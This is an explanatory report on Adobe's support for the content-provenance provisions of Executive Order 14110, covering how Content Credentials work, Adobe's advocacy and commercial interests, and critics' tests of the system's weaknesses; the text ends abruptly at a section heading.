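# Adobe's support for the content authentication provisions of Executive Order 14110

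## What the order asked for and how Content Credentials work

Executive Order 14110 gave United States federal agencies instructions about artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Section 4.5 dealt with synthetic content, roughly the images, video, audio and text that AI makes or alters. Adobe, the software company behind Photoshop, praised the order. It had a product in the field that section 4.5 covered, as it leads the promotion of Content Credentials, a system for attaching a signed history to a digital file.

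### Section 4.5, clause by clause

The order appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its statement of principles committed the administration to "effective labeling and content provenance mechanisms", so that Americans could tell which content came from AI. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and how it changed. Section 4.5 set out four tasks, all for federal officials.

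Clause (a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days to send a report to the president's national security adviser and to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs federal agencies. The report had to identify existing standards, tools and practices, and ones that might still be developed, for six purposes:

- (i) authenticating content and tracking its provenance;
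- (ii) labelling synthetic content, for example by watermarking;
- (iii) detecting synthetic content;
- (iv) stopping generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent;
- (v) testing the software that does any of these things;
- (vi) auditing and maintaining synthetic content.

Under clause (b), Commerce had a further 180 days to write guidance on the existing tools for authenticating digital content and detecting synthetic content, again covering all six purposes. Clause (c), the only one aimed at putting labels on actual files, then gave OMB another 180 days to issue guidance to agencies on labelling and authenticating the content they produce or publish. The stated aim was to strengthen public confidence in official government content.

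Clause (d) had no deadline. It directed the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which maintains the government's purchasing rules, to "consider amending" those rules to take the guidance into account. The council could have complied without amending the rules, as long as it considered doing so.

Each period started only when the step before it was complete. If every office had taken all the time it was allowed, the report would have been due on 26 June 2024, the Commerce guidance on 23 December 2024, and the OMB guidance on 21 June 2025, 600 days after the order was signed and five months after it was revoked.

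Section 4.5 did not require private companies to label content, and it named no standard or vendor. By contrast, section 4.2 had Commerce require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests. Within weeks of the signing, MIT Technology Review's *The Inside Scoop on Watermarking and Content Authentication* pointed out that the order did not require industry or government agencies to use the technology. The article also reported that a senior official had told journalists the White House planned to work with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the standards body behind Content Credentials. That plan is not in the order's text.

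The order defines synthetic content as information "significantly modified or generated by algorithms, including by AI". This definition is broad because it covers algorithms other than AI, and the order does not specify how much modification is significant. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that did the technical work, used a narrower working definition. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), which addresses the six purposes of clause (a), focuses on content that AI has generated or changed in a way that meaningfully affects how people interpret it.

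The order defines watermarking as "embedding information, which is typically difficult to remove, into outputs created by AI" in order to verify the output's authenticity or facts about its provenance. Clause (b) also refers to "digital content authentication", which the order does not define. NIST uses "content authentication" to mean establishing from provenance data that content is authentic.

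### The two organisations behind Content Credentials

Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in 2019, according to Adobe (2024), and still leads it. The CAI is a coalition that promotes the adoption of Content Credentials, while C2PA writes the standard. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded C2PA on 22 February 2021, according to C2PA's own list of announcements. *Content Credentials* (2025), an information sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with Australian, Canadian and British cyber agencies, traces C2PA to a merger of two efforts, the CAI and Project Origin, a similar scheme led by Microsoft and the BBC.

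C2PA is a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for shared software and standards. By September 2025, C2PA (2025) counted more than 300 participating organisations, institutions and individuals, with an 11-member steering committee. Adobe has a seat on the committee. Anyone may use the specification without paying royalties. Adobe does not own the standard in the way it owns Photoshop, but it helped found C2PA and runs the coalition that promotes the standard.

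The standard was still new when Biden signed the order. C2PA released its first specification in January 2022 and introduced the official icon for Content Credentials on 10 October 2023, twenty days before the signing. The specification did not include an official list of trusted signers until January 2024.

### A photograph with a tree removed

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) works through an example in which someone opens a photograph in a made-up editing program, ExampleGenAI Studio, and uses a generative AI tool to remove a tree from the background.

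The program first builds a list of statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. One set of assertions lists the actions. The first action is "opened", at 10:00:00 on 1 April 2025, with a pointer to the original photograph. The second is "edited", ninety seconds later, with the name and version of the software and a standard code for the type of source. The code here means that a generative AI model has altered or added to existing material. (A picture made entirely from a text prompt would begin with "created" and carry a different code.) The program can also record where the edit happened, here a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels, and a note that the area used to contain a tree. Editing tools that do not work in well-defined areas may leave this part out.

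If the original photograph came from a camera that supports Content Credentials, it already has a record. The editing program checks that record and stores it, with the result of the check, in the new record. A later viewer usually has to rely on that result because the new file no longer contains the original pixels.

Next the program ties the record to the image by computing a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's data. Even a tiny change to the data produces a different string. C2PA calls this a hard binding and requires one in every record.

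The program then gathers the assertions into a single structure, called the claim, and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate of the same type that secures websites links the key to its holder, and a viewer's software checks whether the certificate's issuer is on C2PA's trust list. The signer is usually the software or the device. The photographer's name is optional, and C2PA leaves personal identity to extensions of the standard.

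The signature shows that a particular program made these statements and that neither the statements nor the image has changed since, but it does not show that the statements are true. Adobe's *Use Content Credentials*, a help page for customers, says people can trust the information as much as they would trust the app or device that recorded it. A valid record also does not show that a photograph depicts what its caption claims. C2PA's explainer states that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is accurate.

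On a website that supports the system, a viewer sees a small icon on the picture. Andy Parsons, the Adobe executive who directs the CAI, describes the next steps in his written statement *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Clicking the icon opens a panel with a few main facts, such as who made the picture and whether generative AI was involved. For more detail, the viewer can drag the file onto Verify, a public website, and compare the edited version with the original. In the tree example, display software could also draw a box around the altered rectangle.

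Parsons had a similar case in mind, in which a candidate uses AI to remove distracting objects from the background of a photograph of her shaking hands with voters. The handshake happened, so a bare "AI" label would give voters little help in deciding whether to trust the picture. A list of edits would help more. The order's definition of synthetic content is also loose enough that reasonable readers could disagree about whether removing the objects makes the photograph "significantly modified", and therefore synthetic, but a detailed record of the edits is useful in either case.

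### When a platform strips the record

The photographer then posts the picture on a social network, which shrinks it, saves a new copy and discards the metadata (information stored alongside the picture rather than in it), including the Content Credential. This need not involve bad intent, since many websites routinely resize uploads and remove metadata. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* acknowledges that removing metadata remains common even though platforms such as LinkedIn and TikTok have adopted the system. Taking a screenshot of the picture also loses the Content Credential.

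The cryptography in Content Credentials can reveal changes to an attached record, but when a picture has no record, the cryptography can't show whether someone removed one or none was ever made. C2PA and NSA both caution against treating every picture without a record as suspect, because the system is voluntary and people may withhold information for privacy.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a second copy of the record in an online database and, in one of two ways, give the picture a feature that leads back to it.

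An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that software adds to the pixels before publication. Here it holds only an identifier, because a watermark can't hold much data without visibly degrading the picture. Software that finds the pattern uses the identifier to retrieve the full record. Adobe has developed one such watermark, TrustMark, which the CAI says can survive the processing that destroys metadata.

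Software computes a fingerprint from the picture's visible content, without adding anything to the picture. A resized or recompressed copy has nearly the same fingerprint, so the software searches the database for a close match. Because a close match may be wrong, C2PA recommends that a person review whatever the search returns.

The two methods also support each other. Someone could copy the watermark from the tree photograph onto an unrelated image, which would then lead viewers to the wrong record. But the signed record can hold the genuine photograph's fingerprint, which the unrelated image would not match. C2PA and Adobe call the combination of signed metadata, watermark and fingerprint "durable" Content Credentials.

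Recovery works only if somebody stored a copy of the record. Most of Adobe's apps let the user attach the record to the file, publish it to Adobe's cloud, or do both. A record that existed only in the file is lost once a platform strips it. A recovered record is also weaker evidence than an attached one because it describes the file as the program signed it. Its hash will not match the smaller copy on the social network, so the viewer has to judge the match by how closely the two files resemble each other.

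Watermarks withstand careless processing better than deliberate removal. NIST found most current schemes vulnerable to deliberate removal. One attack on images adds random noise until the watermark is unreadable, then uses software to clean up the picture. Researchers have proved that this works against any watermark that changes an image's pixels only slightly, although schemes that build the mark into the generation process may resist it better. Soheil Feizi, a University of Maryland researcher, told MIT Technology Review that watermarks are so unreliable that they provide "basically zero information". He worried, among other things, that an adversary could put a forged White House watermark on a message. Feizi had not studied content authentication, so his verdict does not extend to signed metadata.

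### Which parts of clause (a) each technique fits

The NSA notes that people sometimes confuse Content Credentials with watermarking. A basic Content Credential is signed metadata that accompanies the pixels. Anyone can remove it, so it fails the order's first condition for watermarking, that the information be difficult to remove. The watermark in a durable Content Credential can meet that condition, but the order counts it as watermarking only when the image is an AI output, not an unedited camera photograph.

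| Purpose in clause (a) | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Authentication and provenance | Closest fit: holds the whole signed history | Leads to a stored history | Leads to a stored history, by approximate match |
| (ii) Labelling synthetic content | Fits, through the code for AI sources | Named in the clause as an example | No label of its own |
| (iii) Detecting synthetic content | Works if the record exists and survives | Works if the AI tool added a mark and it survives | Works only if a stored record identifies the content as AI-made |

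Content Credentials differ from detection software, which examines unlabelled pictures for signs of AI. Parsons told senators that such detection "is not the answer", because its error rates are too high and its results arrive after millions of people have seen the fake. NIST uses the term more broadly and also counts reading watermarks and metadata as detection.

The other three purposes have less to do with Content Credentials. A record of origin does not stop a model from producing abusive images, though NIST discusses provenance tracking as one of several supporting measures. For software testing, C2PA now runs a programme that checks whether products follow its specification, but according to C2PA (2026) it launched in late 2025, after the order was revoked. The order does not define "auditing and maintaining" synthetic content, but a signed edit history could plausibly help with an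 audit.

Content Credentials also fit the order better for some media than for others. In January 2025, the NSA judged them most mature for images and least tested for text, which the order's definition of synthetic content included.

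## What Adobe said about the order in 2023 and 2024

### Testimony to the Senate in July 2023

Adobe asked Congress for federal rules on provenance more than three months before Biden signed the order. On 12 July 2023 Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel and chief trust officer, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property. The hearing was about copyright, and Rao's written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), deals mostly with artists whose work AI companies train on or whose style AI users copy.

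Rao presented Content Credentials as a tool for these artists as well as a defence against deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI. An artist could attach a "Do Not Train" tag to a picture, and a program collecting training data could read it. The edit record could also help with copyright. Rao thought the human contribution to a partly AI-made work should qualify for copyright, but that the artist would have to prove which part was human. Someone who made a desert scene by hand and then had AI replace a cactus with a tree could use the record as proof.

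Rao asked Congress to include "provenance requirements in AI legislation for everyone that makes, uses, and distributes content" and to require platforms to keep any attribution attached to the work they receive. Read literally, the first request covers almost anyone who posts a picture, and Rao did not say what those people would have to do.

After the hearing, Senator Thom Tillis, the subcommittee's ranking member, sent Rao follow-up questions. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*, Rao replied that any product or platform that receives content with provenance metadata should have to "preserve and display" it. This goes further than the testimony, under which a social network could have kept the metadata without showing an icon. Rao also asked Congress to support provenance standards such as Content Credentials and C2PA.

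These demands were unusually broad for Adobe. In the same replies, Rao said AI regulation should focus on high-risk uses, such as decisions about health, jobs, housing or finance, to avoid slowing down everything else. The duty to preserve and display provenance would have applied even to low-risk uses such as editing a holiday photograph. Tillis also asked about a survey in which nearly 80% of consumers wanted companies to disclose the use of AI. Rao agreed with the consumers and pointed out that Firefly, the image generator Adobe launched in March 2023, automatically attached Content Credentials marking its output as AI-generated.

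Adobe's proposal for a federal anti-impersonation right, also made at the hearing, came up again on the day of the order. The right would let artists sue anyone who intentionally used AI to imitate their work for commercial gain. The law would set statutory damages, so artists would not have to prove how much money the imitation had cost them.

### The White House commitments of September 2023

On 12 September 2023, Adobe and seven other companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, signed voluntary commitments on AI at the White House's invitation. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had made similar pledges in July. The fifth of the eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) was to develop ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both".

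The words "or both" mattered for Adobe because a company could keep the promise with signed metadata alone, without embedding anything in the pixels. The label had to identify the service or model that made the content, but did not have to identify the user. Signers also agreed to provide tools for checking whether an item came from their system, and to work with other companies and standards bodies on a shared technical framework.

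The promise was limited in several ways. It left out text, which the order's definition of synthetic content later included. It applied only to models more powerful overall than the company's best existing model, and only to systems introduced after the company had developed its watermarking system. It also exempted content that people can readily distinguish from reality, which would seem to exclude obvious cartoons. None of it was legally binding, as Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023) noted.

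In its announcement, the White House shortened the promise to "robust technical mechanisms", "such as a watermarking system", and left out provenance. Anyone who read only that summary could have concluded that Adobe had promised a watermark. The pledge probably required little new from Adobe for images, since Firefly was already attaching Content Credentials.

Rao told Axios that he was "really excited to see the White House step in", and that Adobe needed "that momentum from the White House" to get its initiatives where they needed to be. He had just mentioned the CAI as one of them. These remarks are the plainest public account of what Adobe wanted from the administration before the order, which was backing for an effort that Adobe was already leading. Rao had asked Congress in July to impose a labelling requirement, but he did not ask the administration for one in these remarks.

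Adobe also promoted its anti-impersonation proposal that day, now called the Federal Anti-Impersonation Right (FAIR) Act, and urged the other signers to support it. *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Rao argued in a blog post that copyright protects an artist's works but "doesn't cover style". He thought this gap mattered less when copying a style closely took skill and time.

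### The day of the signing

The White House had said in September that it was drafting an executive order, and Biden signed it on 30 October. The next day the White House (2023) published a page of praise from politicians, companies, unions and advocacy groups. Adobe's entry is one sentence from Rao, dated 30 October, in which he welcomed the administration's investment in the growth of AI and described the order as "a framework for responsible AI practices".

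Only this sentence of Rao's statement appears to be public. In it, Rao praises the order as a whole but does not mention watermarking, authentication, provenance or section 4.5, so the sentence is not a specific endorsement of the content authentication provisions.

The omission is weak evidence of Adobe's views. Of the nine entries under "Industry Leaders", only the one from Digimarc, a watermarking company, mentions watermarking, and none mentions content authentication. The White House may also have shortened Rao's statement and cut a passage on provenance. It printed only a short version of Digimarc's statement. McCormack's *Statement from Digimarc CEO, Riley McCormack, on Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which is the full text, discusses the Commerce Department's task at length.

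On the day the order came out, Axios linked Adobe more strongly to section 4.5. Its round-up of reactions said Adobe "championed content authentication in the EO" and wanted Congress to pass an anti-impersonation bill to protect artists. "Championed" could mean that Adobe pressed for the provisions while officials were drafting the order, or that it spoke up for them once they were public. The article has no quotation from Adobe that would show which is correct.

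### Parsons's statement of 8 November

Nine days after the signing, Parsons, the CAI's director, gave the specific praise that Rao's sentence lacked. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was holding a series of meetings on AI called Insight Forums, and Axios' *Elections and privacy featured in next AI forums* (2023) named Parsons among the participants in the session on democracy and elections. Parsons's written statement gave senators two examples of what worried Adobe: a fake video of Ukraine's President Zelensky ordering his troops to surrender, and a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which had moved financial markets.

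Parsons called the order "an important step forward" towards a framework for responsible AI. "Requiring federal agencies to use provenance to label the content they create," he said, would help show the public that government information was authentic. He also expected it to help make authentication a global standard.

The order did not contain that requirement. Clause (c) only required OMB to issue guidance to agencies, after a series of earlier deadlines, so no agency had to label anything when Parsons wrote. The clause also did not specify provenance as the method, so OMB could have recommended visible labels, watermarks or a combination.

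Parsons's statement can be read more charitably, since OMB exists partly to tell agencies what to do, and its guidance might well have become a requirement. *Byte-Sized Steps*, from the law firm Jenner & Block, similarly expected the government to use the Commerce report for "instructing federal agencies on how to label and authenticate content". An MIT Technology Review article likewise quoted a line that agencies "will use these tools", but noted that the order did not oblige them to. Still, Parsons described an outcome as settled when it was at most likely. The difference mattered because Trump revoked the order before OMB's guidance was due.

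### What Adobe wanted beyond the order

Parsons ended with four recommendations, all of which went further than section 4.5.

In the most ambitious proposal, Parsons said that Congress should consider requiring election campaigns to build Content Credentials and provenance into their online communications. Adobe had recently asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, for "Content Credentials, or similar provenance technology" in all federal campaign materials. The FEC was then considering a petition for rules on AI in campaign advertising. The order's labelling clause covered only what federal agencies produce or publish, so it did not apply to candidates' advertisements.

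Parsons also asked Congress to require that provenance metadata stay with content wherever it goes, repeating a request about platforms that Rao had made and that Adobe had also put to the FEC. Such a rule would not help when a user posts a screenshot of the content instead.

Parsons wanted Washington to help, rather than compel, the state and local governments that run American elections. Bodies such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Election Assistance Commission could publish best practices that could encourage states and localities to use provenance and to require it in campaign content. The last recommendation was for the House and the Senate to require provenance in their own digital content. Parsons believed the order had already done something close to this for federal agencies, but the order did not cover Congress.

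The case for the campaign rule depends on how voters react to a picture without a provenance record. Parsons hoped that people would come to expect provenance on important news and would "know to be skeptical" of important news without it. C2PA cautions against this inference, and Parsons acknowledged in the same statement that some creators may leave information out for fear of reprisals. If people reasoned this way, a war photographer who stayed anonymous for safety would lose their trust.

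The inference is sounder for campaign material. If every campaign had to attach a record and every platform had to keep it, an advertisement without one would be suspect. With only the first rule, honest campaigns would comply but platforms would go on stripping the records, and voters would learn to distrust genuine advertisements along with fake ones. Parsons's description of Content Credentials as "indelibly part of the content" is hard to square with his request for a law against removing them. He did mention watermarks and cloud copies as ways to recover a lost record, but these don't make the record itself indelible.

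### Rao's claim to have advised on the order

In April 2024 Rao wrote an article for the blog of BSA, a software trade association whose board he sat on. Most of it promotes Content Credentials and the CAI, which by then had more than 3,000 members, up from 1,500 at the time of his Senate testimony. Near the end, Rao says that Adobe has been "honored to advise on the development of important policy" on AI, and gives as examples the order, NIST's launch of a consortium for its AI Safety Institute, and the European Union's AI Act.

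In that sentence, Adobe publicly claimed a part in shaping the order but did not say whom it advised, when, or on which section. The verb could cover a meeting with the people drafting the text, a written submission, or a general briefing on how provenance works, and Rao also uses it for a foreign law and for the launch of a consortium.

Other evidence makes some contact very likely. The administration was already drafting the order when Adobe signed the voluntary commitments. The White House said that the Commerce Secretary and the president's chief of staff convened industry leaders that day to announce the commitments. Mounir Ibrahim, who co-chaired C2PA's governmental affairs team, told MIT Technology Review that the group had been in "regular contact" with federal agencies, including the White House and the National Security Council, but he was speaking for C2PA and not for Adobe.

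These contacts do not show that Adobe wrote section 4.5, and the text is mixed evidence of whose advice the drafters took. Clause (a) lists authentication and provenance first among its six purposes, which fits Adobe's priorities. But the section also calls for work on detecting synthetic content, an approach that Parsons told senators was "not the answer", and it names watermarking but not signed metadata. The absence of a duty on platforms is little evidence either way, because Adobe had asked Congress for that duty and section 4.5 only instructs federal officials.

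Other companies shared Adobe's interests. Microsoft also co-founded C2PA and had signed its own commitments in July, two months before Adobe did. Officials seeking advice on provenance could have heard much the same advice from several members of the coalition. Crediting Adobe with any particular phrase in the order would require a draft, a meeting record or a submission from before 30 October 2023, and Rao's article does not cite one.

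## What Adobe stood to gain, and what critics said

Adobe had commercial reasons to welcome section 4.5, whether or not its advice shaped the text. Official guidance could have favoured the standard that Adobe co-founded. Federal agencies could have adopted Content Credentials, new purchasing rules could have created demand, and labels could have made Firefly, Adobe's image generator, easier to sell. Adobe's own documents directly support only the benefit to Firefly, and only in part.

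### Four possible benefits

The Commerce Department's guidance probably mattered most to Adobe. If officials had recommended C2PA's specification, Adobe would have had a head start over competitors that used other methods. This is an inference, because the order named no standard. Two outside observers, DiResta and Willner (2023), wrote in *White House AI Executive Order Takes On Complexity of Content Integrity Issues* two days after the signing that the order "adds a government imprimatur" to what had largely been an industry effort.

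Clause (c), on labelling official content, could have led agencies to use Content Credentials. Adobe's annual report for fiscal 2023 listed government among the target markets for its document software, Acrobat. This shows that Adobe was interested in public-sector customers, but it is an inference that OMB's guidance would have brought new sales. An agency that already had Photoshop could have switched on Content Credentials there, and others could have used free tools.

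The purchasing clause is the most speculative way Adobe could have gained, because it only required the council that maintains the purchasing rules to consider changing them. If the council had required contractors to attach provenance data to the pictures and videos they deliver, the contractors would have needed software that does so.

The evidence that Adobe stood to gain is better for Firefly. In the 2023 report, Adobe told investors that every asset made with Firefly includes Content Credentials, "bringing more trust and transparency to digital content". In the same passage, Adobe also reassured businesses that it trained the model on licensed and out-of-copyright material and indemnifies certain business customers against intellectual property claims over most Firefly output. Adobe makes much the same pitch in its *Form 10-K* for the year to 28 November 2025. Adobe therefore used the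 labels to sell Firefly, but it is an inference that the order would have made them more valuable to buyers.

The labels also look like a minor selling point. Adobe's 2023 report lists ten competitive factors in its creative and document business, including price and ease of use, but not provenance. Adobe thought Firefly competed well because it was built into other Adobe products and "designed to be safe for commercial use". None of Adobe's three reporting segments was specific to Content Credentials, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the system earns.

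### What Adobe gives away and what it sells

Competitors would have shared any gain from wider use of the royalty-free standard, which developers can implement with open-source code. The standard's label also sets Firefly apart less as more competitors attach it. By January 2024, OpenAI had agreed to label images from DALL·E 3, a competitor of Firefly, according to *Adobe says its war on deepfakes could help* (Jones, 2024). *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined files from ten AI tools in September 2026 and found verifiable Content Credentials in the output of six: Adobe, CapCut, Gemini, Grok, OpenAI and Runway.

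Adobe sells services built on the standard. *Content authenticity arrives for enterprises*, an undated Adobe announcement, introduced one of them, Content Authenticity for Enterprise. The announcement probably dates from autumn 2025, because it mentions Google's Pixel 10 as a recent release and the launch of C2PA's conformance programme earlier that year. It gives no price. The service automatically attaches Content Credentials to marketing material. Customers can also build the system into their own publishing software, sign files with a company certificate, and embed watermarks that link published copies to the originals in their archives.

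Adobe said its customers wanted, among other things, "compliance with emerging regulations around AI content disclosure". This is the clearest evidence that labelling rules help Adobe's sales. Those regulations can't include Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked months earlier, and Adobe launched the service about two years after Rao and Parsons praised the order. But Adobe also said that enterprises had been asking for such a product "for years", so it may well have seen a market for one in 2023.

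Adobe also uses its position in C2PA to attract customers. Adobe's *Building Trust with Customers in the Age of AI* (2026), a presentation for businesses, gives "technology leadership" as the first reason to choose Adobe, citing its role in driving the open standard. It also notes that Adobe chairs C2PA's technical working group, and promotes "Private Content Credentials", which let a company track every version of a picture without revealing confidential details to outsiders. Official backing for the standard would have strengthened this pitch.

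Other companies can make a similar offer. blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026) reports that Fotoware, a Norwegian company that sells software for managing digital files, launched a C2PA product in September 2026. Adobe sells that kind of software too, so Fotoware can compete with Adobe using a standard that Adobe co-founded.

The labels can also cost Adobe business. Content Credentials were optional in Photoshop in January 2024. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), Adobe now says its apps automatically write legally required labels when someone uses certain generative AI tools, and users can't turn these labels off. The New York Times has told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments for the paper. It is concerned that the program may use AI without photographers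 noticing and mark their pictures as AI-generated. The Times imposed this restriction despite having committed to the CAI, a provenance initiative, years earlier.

### Digimarc, Reality Defender and Adobe

Other companies judged the order with their own products in mind. On the day of the signing, Digimarc, which sells digital watermarks, said it "fully supports" the administration's actions and welcomed "clear direction regarding the role watermarking must play" (Digimarc, 2023). Its statement went further than the order, since section 4.5 gave watermarking as one example of labelling and did not require anyone to use it.

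Ben Colman, chief executive of the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, was more critical. In Fox Business' *President Biden's AI executive order has 'dangerous limitations'*, he credited the administration with acting early but objected to its faith in watermarking and provenance, which Microsoft, Adobe, Arm and Intel had developed and promoted. He called this "a bit of a walled garden approach" and "quite a bit self-serving", with large companies asking the public to let them govern themselves. He wanted the government to prioritise detection. Reality Defender's software checks files for signs of AI and scores them from 0 to 99%. Colman suggested showing people such a score, or a detection company's results, before they post something.

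Some of this criticism fits Adobe poorly. Colman described the companies' position as "no need for any regulations", but Adobe had asked Congress for provenance requirements in July. "Walled garden" is also a poor description of a specification that anyone may use for free. However, viewing software checks signers against C2PA's trust list, which gives the coalition some control over whose signatures are trusted.

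Parsons's view that detection "is not the answer" served Adobe's interests, just as Colman's view served Reality Defender's and Digimarc's view served its own. These interests are a reason to check the claims against other evidence, but they don't make any of the claims wrong.

One such source is the human rights organisation WITNESS, which runs a rapid-response service for suspected deepfakes. It is not neutral either, since it belongs to C2PA and co-chairs the coalition's taskforce on threats and harms. In *Request for Information Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024), a comment NIST had invited under the order, WITNESS reported that detection tools often need an expert to interpret their results and often fail on unfamiliar generation techniques. It added that public use of these tools had increased doubt about genuine footage. DiResta and Willner gave an example from the Israel-Hamas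 war, when people dismissed authentic pictures of atrocities after an AI detector misjudged them.

This supports Parsons's doubts about relying on detection. But WITNESS still considered detection critical, along with signed metadata and media literacy, partly because some AI content will have no signed metadata. Colman accepted that provenance is helpful, so he disagreed with Adobe mainly about which method the government should put first.

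### Bad actors and anonymous speakers

Colman's more substantial objection was that criminals and state-backed hackers will not follow a labelling scheme. DiResta and Willner agreed, although they strongly support watermarking and content authentication. People with open-source models can leave the watermark out. If platforms then rely on labels to find AI content, an unlabelled fake may look legitimate.

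Rao answered that honest people have a reason to take part. As Jones reported in Fortune, he advised anyone who wants to be believed to attach Content Credentials. On this view, forgers don't need to cooperate, because a fake would lack the record that a genuine picture has. This works only once most genuine pictures have records. DiResta and Willner expected an intermediate period in which older devices and many publishers do not participate, and viewers see real pictures with and without certification alongside fakes with and without marks. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that platforms could deter people from stripping the metadata from AI images only by treating missing metadata as suspicious, which would require provenance on all content, synthetic or not.

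WITNESS warned that viewers might distrust a citizen journalist who avoids content authentication tools for safety, while trusting a state television channel that uses them. It also feared that governments could use the tools to collect personal information and stifle speech. It wanted records to show how AI contributed to a picture without identifying who made it, and edit histories for content made without AI to always be opt-in.

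Adobe replies that a creator's name is optional in Content Credentials. WITNESS accepted that C2PA does not require anyone's identity, but worried that this protection might not survive widespread adoption. Adobe's statements give some grounds for that worry. After fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread online in January 2024, Rao suggested that Content Credentials could make it easier to track down people who post abusive images. He called helping victims in this way a "framework of an idea" and not yet a plan, but a repressive government could use the same kind of record to identify dissidents. The broad duty that Rao had proposed to Congress, covering everyone who makes or distributes content, would also be hard to reconcile with an opt-in system.

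### Removal and forgery

Removing a record takes little skill. In its guide to AI labels, the online publication Indicator reports that cropping an AI-generated video, or saving it on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere, was enough to strip the metadata that many services rely on.

Adobe replies that its watermarks can lead back to a stored record, and Parsons and Rao asked Congress to stop platforms from removing the metadata. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) gives the watermark argument some support. It finds that good watermarks withstand more changes than metadata and can reliably hold a pointer to Content Credentials, but it recommends watermarks only for information that is not critical to security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends combining Content Credentials with watermarking and other safeguards.

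A provenance record can mislead even when it stays attached to its file. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the security of the C2PA specification and of products that use it. The team, which included an NSA researcher, concluded that C2PA did not meet its own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

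In one example critics gave, a photographer, Adam Horshack, had shown how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked its certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns.

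In its enterprise announcement, Adobe had cited the Pixel 10's top security rating as evidence that the system was ready to expand. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location recorded in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, and an approved checking tool did not detect the change because the phone's signature did not cover the location data.

Another example involves the kind of official content that clause (c) was meant to protect. A picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025. A year later, the unchanged file failed in both the CAI's and Adobe's tools, partly because certificates had expired. Some states and agencies must keep records for longer than a year, and federal law requires officials to retain election records for 22 months.

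The researchers also cited an Adobe video as an example of misleading promotion that could lead people to trust the system too much. They still called C2PA a promising idea and noted that the January 2026 version of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro had adopted some of their suggestions. The April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### Tests on social media

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms in October 2025. Every platform removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

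That month, Indicator published a larger test of 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Parsons conceded that "display on platforms is inconsistent", explaining that some platforms read the data for internal purposes without showing it to users. He expected more platforms to display it in the coming months.

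Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, attributed some of the failures to platforms reading only certain kinds of metadata. Pinterest, for example, recognised OpenAI's C2PA data but not Google's.

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from the ten AI tools in their study to four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%, even though 15 of the 17 files had detectable provenance signals.

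| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's March 2026 audit | Labelled in the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |

The two columns do not show a trend, because the tests used different AI tools and the September samples were small. Instagram's jump may partly reflect which tools' files the researchers uploaded. Adobe's files did no better than average in September. Platforms labelled four of the seven uploads, but X labelled neither of its two files and TikTok did not label the image.

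An "AI" label also gives viewers less information than a Content Credential. A platform can read the credential, add a label and then discard the credential, so viewers learn that AI was involved but not what it changed. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original signals. The exceptions were signals that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could read, including Google's invisible watermark, SynthID. That result supports Digimarc's case for watermarks and Adobe's decision to add them to Content Credentials.

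## What became of the provisions, and what Adobe has asked for since

### NIST's report and Adobe's comments

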